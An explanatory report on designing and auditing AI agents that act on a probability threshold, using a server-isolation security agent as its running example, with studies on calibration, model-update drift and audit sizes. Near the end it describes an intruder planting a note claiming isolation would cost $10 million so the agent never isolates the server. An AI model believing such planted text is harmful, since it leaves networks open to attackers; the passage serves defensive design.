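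Calling a model cautious can also be misleading, because caution can mean different things in different studies. A model that weights missed threats heavily will send more patients to hospital and isolate more machines. The triage study treats this as prioritizing safety, while OpenSec counts the mistaken isolations as a lack of restraint. In *Act or Escalate?*, the cautious choice is to leave the decision to a human.

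The four studies tested no model newer than Claude Fable 5, so their figures may not apply to later versions. In OpenSec, Sonnet 4.5 took a wrong action in 18 of 40 incidents, and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 37 of 40.

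## Training and auditing an agent to keep a stated tolerance

Engineers can build a 5% threshold into an agent in two ways. With a fixed rule, a language model only estimates the probability of an intrusion, and ordinary code isolates the server if the estimate is above 5%. With a learned rule, the model receives the costs along with the evidence and decides whether to isolate the server.

### A fixed rule in code

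Code can compare the model's estimate with the threshold without error, and a principal can change the threshold by editing one number. The model doesn't need the costs, and leaving them out of its input keeps them from influencing its estimate. The code can also enforce a prohibition on an action, such as isolating the payroll server, by removing it from the list of options.

*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (Sun, 2026) compared the two designs using a small open model from IBM. In one test, the agent had to decide whether it had retrieved enough passages to answer a question or should fetch more. For 50 of the questions, the answer appeared only in the later passages. The agent found 6 or 7 of these answers when the model made the decision, and 43 or 44 when the model only estimated whether the passages were sufficient and code applied a threshold (the paper's text and table differ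 by one). In 64% of the failures when the model made the decision, its output stated that the answer was missing, but the agent stopped searching anyway.

A fixed rule also makes failures easier to trace. In another of Sun's tests, an agent built on Llama 3 had to schedule a meeting and ask for any missing details. With one detail missing, it succeeded 75% of the time. The logs showed that the estimate and the rule had both worked, but the agent then asked about details it already knew. Limiting its questions to the missing details raised the success rate to 100%. Both models were small, and Sun expects some of these gaps to narrow as models improve.

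A fixed rule is only as good as the estimate it receives. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes other limits of a fixed policy: it can choose only among actions that someone has listed, it stops learning, and people who deal with it regularly can work out how it decides and exploit that.

The code also needs costs as numbers. If a colleague writes that the payroll run is tonight, a person or program has to convert that message into a higher cost of isolation. A model that weighs costs itself could use the message directly, if it weighs them correctly.

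### Teaching a model to weigh costs

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models can learn to do this. They used six open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest with 12 billion parameters. They wrote 200 short cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions and machine failures.

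They first asked each model for the probability of the event five times, without mentioning costs, and averaged the answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence and a pair of costs, and asked for both a probability and a decision. The five pairs of costs implied thresholds of 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% and 91%. Each pair appeared in eight framings, two of each kind below. The last column applies them to the server and its 5% threshold, in thousands of dollars:

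| Kind of framing | Versions in the study | Server example |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Intervention, insurance | Pay 20 to avoid a loss of 400 if there is an intruder |
| Bet | Wager, trading contract | Risk 20 to win 380 if there is an intruder |
| Sure or uncertain payment | Flat fee, cash offer | Take 20 now, or 400 only if there is an intruder |
| Ratio | Costs of errors, rewards for correct decisions | A missed intruder is 19 times as bad as a false isolation |

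An agent that minimises expected cost should use the same probability threshold for acting, however the problem is framed. When the untrained models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same answer, compared with half for a coin toss. The larger models did little better than the smaller ones.

When the prompt included costs, the probabilities themselves also shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation explains, which would make a 5% threshold meaningless.

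Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on worked answers that paired each model's earlier probability with the action implied by that probability and the costs. They never used real outcomes as targets, so the training could make a model more consistent but not better informed. A model that underestimates the chance of an intrusion would learn to act consistently on that underestimate.

Training on short answers, with no written reasoning, reduced contradictory decisions for every model and cut the shift in probabilities to between 2 and 12 points. Training on written-out calculations reduced contradictory decisions even further. The three strongest models then made them less than 2% of the time on familiar framings, compared with 5% to 8% overall when the same models reasoned without training.

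The models applied what they had learned to new subjects. For five of the six trained on short answers, the rate of contradictory decisions on unseen subjects was within 3 points of the rate on familiar ones, and for the sixth it was lower. The models had more trouble with new payoff structures. When the researchers left both versions of one kind of framing out of training, the models trained on short answers still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions that used it. Training on one version helped with the other.

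Three of the models trained on written-out calculations did worse on unfamiliar kinds of framing than they had before training, when they were simply asked to reason. An agent trained only on costs stated as ratios might therefore mishandle an insurance quote that it would have interpreted correctly without that training.

Unlike the decisions, the shift in probabilities grew more with a new subject than with a new framing. A new framing added at most 2 points to the shift in the models trained on short answers, but a new subject doubled or tripled it. Engineers therefore need to test the decisions with new framings and the probabilities with new subjects.

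A fixed rule would have prevented every contradictory decision, because code always applies the threshold to the stated probability. A learned comparison therefore adds little when the costs are available as numbers. It is more useful when the costs are described in ordinary language, but its reliability then depends on the wording. The study also used no threshold below 9%, so it provides little evidence of how well a trained model would handle a 1% threshold.

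### Recognising that a cost is missing

A model that reads costs from text must also detect when a cost is missing. In a second experiment, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. One case concerned a student who might drop out. The prompt included the cost of failing to help a student who then left, but the cost of unnecessary help was replaced with a sentence about the intervention taking about 45 minutes. The correct response was to report a probability, name the missing cost and make no decision.

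Without training or reasoning, the models correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering that nothing was missing would have scored 50%. Training on short answers raised accuracy to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. But the trained models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of the cases where nothing was missing.

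The researchers therefore combined two trained models. The first checked for missing costs and passed the cases it classified as complete to the second, which was trained only on complete cases. For five of the six original models, this arrangement was the most accurate, getting 88% to 99% of cases entirely correct.

The test made missing cost figures easier to notice than they would be in practice, because every prompt listed missing information among the possible answers. It also didn't penalize the models for making no decision. On a real network, an agent that names the missing figure and waits leaves the server running. If an intruder is 50% likely and nobody replies, waiting costs $200,000 on average. The principal should therefore say what the agent must do until someone supplies the figure, such as temporarily block the server.

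### When the model changes and the threshold doesn't

An agent that passed every test can stop keeping its tolerance after a model update. Suppose the old model was calibrated and the new one outputs half the probability for the same server. If the threshold stays at 5%, the agent isolates a server only when the true probability is above 10%. It leaves a server with a true probability of 9% running, with a regret of $16,000.

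*When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) measured this effect in an assistant that listens to a conversation and decides when to offer its user a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold across six models. In the worst case, using another model's threshold lowered a model's F1 score by 28 points. The F1 score combines false alarms and missed cases on a scale from 0 to 100.

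Successive versions of one model can also differ in severity, and not always in the same direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared how severely models marked essays from public collections, including Brazil's ENEM exam. Marks shifted by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then by 133 points in the opposite direction from 4.5 to 4.6. The second shift is about two thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria.

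A company may not choose when the model it uses changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its content-moderation service, and warns customers that they may need to recalibrate policies that use the service's scores.

A new threshold isn't always enough to repair the damage. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals, and found a different problem in each:

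| Update | Main change | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Scores became more lenient | Recalibrate |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Proposals changed places in the ranking | Score everything again, or keep the old model |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals received the same score | Don't use the new model |

Moving the server agent's threshold can compensate for a general rise or fall in the estimates. If the new model ranks the servers differently, no threshold will reproduce the old decisions, and engineers need known outcomes to find out which ranking is better. If the new model reports 5% for almost every server, no threshold can separate those servers.

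The average score would have hidden the Mistral model's failure, because it showed only a moderate shift towards leniency. The model's written comments were still specific to each proposal, so someone who read only those might also have missed the failure. Average accuracy can hide problems too. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found that an update can raise average accuracy while making a model wrong on cases it used to get right, and that no single signal predicts which cases.

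### How truthful feedback can distort probabilities

Further training can also make a threshold unsuitable. Developers often train models on comparisons, in which a judge says which of two answers is better. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a common way of learning from these comparisons can distort accurate probabilities even when the judge is always truthful (*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*).

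The researchers simulated a robot arm pushing a small cube past an object that it must not touch. A language model read a description of each push and gave probabilities for 12 possible outcomes. Nine of these were hazards, in which the cube fell or something touched the object. The researchers ran every push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error, so they knew exactly how often each outcome occurred. For new layouts, the model's estimates of the total hazard probability were initially off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

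The feedback came from a judge who saw two possible outcomes and chose the one closer to what had happened. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for learning from such choices, treats each outcome's probability as its strength in the comparison, so an outcome twice as probable as another should win two out of three times.

An outcome that never happens can still win comparisons. Suppose a push sends the cube to its target half the time and off the table half the time, and never leaves it in between. "In between" is closer to the truth than "at the target" when the cube falls off, and closer than "off the table" when the cube reaches the target. All three outcomes win half of their comparisons against each of the others, so the Bradley-Terry method gives each a probability of one third. The correct probability of "in between" is zero, and more comparisons wouldn't correct this error.

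In the experiment, this training moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produced. A method that accounted for the judge's rule avoided this error when trained on the same comparisons, so the comparisons themselves did not cause it.

The robot made a push only if the model's hazard probability was below a threshold. Shi and colleagues chose 23% for the original model, with a hazard costing three times as much as a success was worth. After the feedback, the model overestimated the hazards, and with the same threshold the robot wrongly rejected about 13% of all pushes, up from 1.7%. If a success is worth 100 points, the average results were:

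| Model | Threshold | Points per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 23% | 13.2 |
| After feedback, inherited threshold | 23% | 10.3 |
| After feedback, re-tuned threshold | 42% to 46% | 13.1 to 13.4 |

Re-tuning the threshold worked because the feedback had inflated the hazard probabilities without greatly changing which pushes looked riskier. But the researchers needed the true outcomes for a separate set of layouts to do this, and engineers usually turn to comparisons because they don't have such data.

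Changing the threshold also does not correct the probabilities. When the model had to choose the best of several pushes, which requires no threshold, its choices were 5 to 6 points worse than those of the model that accounted for the judge's rule.

The harm depended on where the misplaced probability went. Nearly half of it went to physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that had fallen below the table while still resting on it, and all of these counted as hazards. With the impossible outcomes removed, about 29 points were still misplaced, but the average loss from the inherited threshold was below 1 point. In some runs where a hazard was weighted nine times as heavily as a success, the exaggerated hazard estimates helped by making the robot more careful.

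The experiment used one small model and one simulated task, so it can't show how common the problem is in commercial models. But a security team could easily create the same conditions by training an agent on analysts' judgments about which of two accounts of an incident is closer to what happened. After this kind of training, engineers should compare the agent's probabilities with real outcomes before they reuse its threshold.

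### An audit in six steps

An audit should test how the agent decides, because a correct decision can still turn out badly. Before the audit, the principal should write down the tolerance in numbers and decide what result counts as a pass.

1. Locate the threshold. Give the agent cases with known probabilities close to 5%, such as 2%, 3%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 12%, and repeat each one several times. Past incidents can supply them. If 6% of servers with a certain pattern of alerts had an intruder, a new server with that pattern is a 6% case.
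2. Reword the costs. Present the same cases as insurance, a bet, a ratio and a plain threshold, including some wordings that the agent never saw in training. The decisions should stay the same.
3. Mirror the costs. Tell the agent that a false isolation is 19 times as bad as a missed intrusion. Its threshold should rise to about 95%. A model can fail this test by moving in the wrong direction, as some did in the diabetes study, or by not moving far enough.
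4. Withhold a cost. Replace it with an irrelevant detail of the same length. The agent should name the missing cost and take whatever temporary step the principal has specified.
5. Sample live decisions on both sides of the threshold. Have investigators examine some of the servers that the agent isolated and some that it left running.
6. Repeat the audit after every update to the model, its instructions or its detectors. Run the old version twice on the same cases, to see how much its answers vary anyway, and then run the new one.

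The first four steps show whether the agent interprets its tolerance correctly, and they are simpler if a fixed rule in code makes the comparison. Engineers can then check the code once and concentrate on the model's probabilities. If the model can see the costs in its prompt, engineers should still vary them to make sure that its probabilities don't change.

Banks already use a version of the fifth step. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, describes "below-the-line testing", in which reviewers examine transactions that fell just short of an alert. It advises lowering the threshold if they keep finding suspicious ones. When errors have unequal costs, reviewers also need to know how many to expect. Just below a correct 5% threshold, nearly one server in 20 should have an intruder. If investigators examine 200 servers that the agent gave a 4% to 5% chance of having an intruder,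 they should expect to find about nine intruders. Finding 20 would suggest that the agent's estimates are too low.

Some of the sample should come from far below the threshold. If the agent estimates a 0.1% chance of an intruder on a server that has been compromised, investigators who check only cases just below the threshold will never find that server.

### How many cases an audit needs

The number of cases depends on the claim the principal wants to support. As with the limit on false isolations, ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 cases without a mistake, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. If the agent makes a mistake during the test, it needs a longer one:

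| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no mistakes | With one mistake | With two mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,700 | about 6,300 |

The principal has to choose the number of permitted mistakes in advance. An auditor who keeps adding cases until the agent passes will eventually pass some agents that should fail.

The shortest test often rejects good agents. An agent that makes a mistake in 0.5% of cases is well within the 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without a mistake. A longer test that allows a few mistakes rejects fewer of these agents.

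These error counts require cases with clear answers, such as a server with a 0.5% or 60% chance of an intruder. Isolating a server at 4.9% is technically a mistake, but the regret is only $400. Cases this close to the threshold are more useful for locating it than for counting errors.

The cases also have to be independent. Three hundred rewordings of one incident test the agent's response to wording but provide little evidence about how it handles other incidents. To show that the rate is below 1% in each of eight framings, the auditor needs about 2,400 cases, and the agent must pass all of them. Zhang and Yang needed only about 200 model calls to classify the effect of an update, but they were looking for large changes in scores, not trying to rule out rare mistakes.

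### Whether test behaviour predicts behaviour in use

Smolin and Wilder posed the same decisions to models as thresholds, costs and bets, and tried to predict a model's decisions in a wording or subject area left out of their analysis. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate even when both the wording and the subject area were new. For weaker models they became much less accurate, so an auditor would need to test those models in each setting separately. These tests covered only single decisions, whereas an agent on a network makes many in a row with tools that can fail.

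A small set of test cases can also misstate how much an update changes a model. When Zhang and Yang compared GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two models fell on opposite sides of the cutoff for 12.5% of the test proposals but for 33% of a wider collection. The test correctly showed that the new model was stricter but understated how many decisions would change. Recalibrating on the test proposals reduced the disagreement in the wider collection only to 19%. For the Gemma update, the test overstated the change, with an average shift nearly three times as large on the test proposals as on the wider collection.

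Results for one task may not apply to another. The Mistral model that gave nearly every research proposal the same score could still tell good examples from bad when it reviewed code. A general certificate for the model would not have shown this difference, so an audit should test the agent on the particular job it will do.

Public test cases become less useful over time. The proposals in the same study came from past conference submissions, and Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of them, compared with 12% for Qwen 3.5. An auditor should therefore keep some cases private and replace them regularly.

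Engineers can narrow the gap between testing and use by running the new agent alongside the old one without letting the new one act. They can record which servers it would have isolated and investigate the cases where the two agents disagree. This uses real evidence at no risk to the network, but it can't show how an attacker would adapt to the new agent or what the agent's actions would cause, so the live samples in the fifth step are still necessary after it takes over.

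### Who may change the tolerance

The two designs differ in who can change the threshold. A fixed rule's threshold can sit in a settings file that only a few people may edit, while a learned rule's threshold may be open to change by anyone who can put text in front of the model. For example, an intruder could leave a note on a server saying that isolating it would cost $10 million, and an agent that believed the note would never isolate the server. With a fixed rule, false evidence can still lower the model's estimate, but a false statement about costs has no effect if the code reads the costs from a protected file.

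Banks face a similar question with software that flags suspicious payments. In *Automated Transaction Monitoring*, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells financial institutions to limit access to these systems, test them before and after each change, and require approval for changes from a compliance officer, the money laundering reporting officer, or senior management. In the United States, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* instructs bank examiners to check that someone has independently verified the programming of the software's filters.

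The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts throughout a model's life. Independence matters for a server agent because the people closest to it may have a stake in where its threshold is set. A manager whose bonus depends on uptime has a reason to raise it, and a security manager blamed for intrusions has one to lower it.

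For an agent built on a language model, approval should also cover changes that don't mention the threshold. A new model, more training or an edited prompt can shift the threshold the agent acts on as much as changing the stated number would. The UAE guidance recommends a review at least once a year, which is not often enough for an agent whose model changes every few months.

Emergencies need a faster procedure. If the agent starts isolating healthy servers across the company, the engineer on duty should be able to suspend it immediately. SecODD would similarly withdraw the agent's authority after repeated false positives. But suspending the agent leaves intruders free to act until a person responds, so an emergency change should expire after a few hours unless someone with authority over the tolerance renews it.
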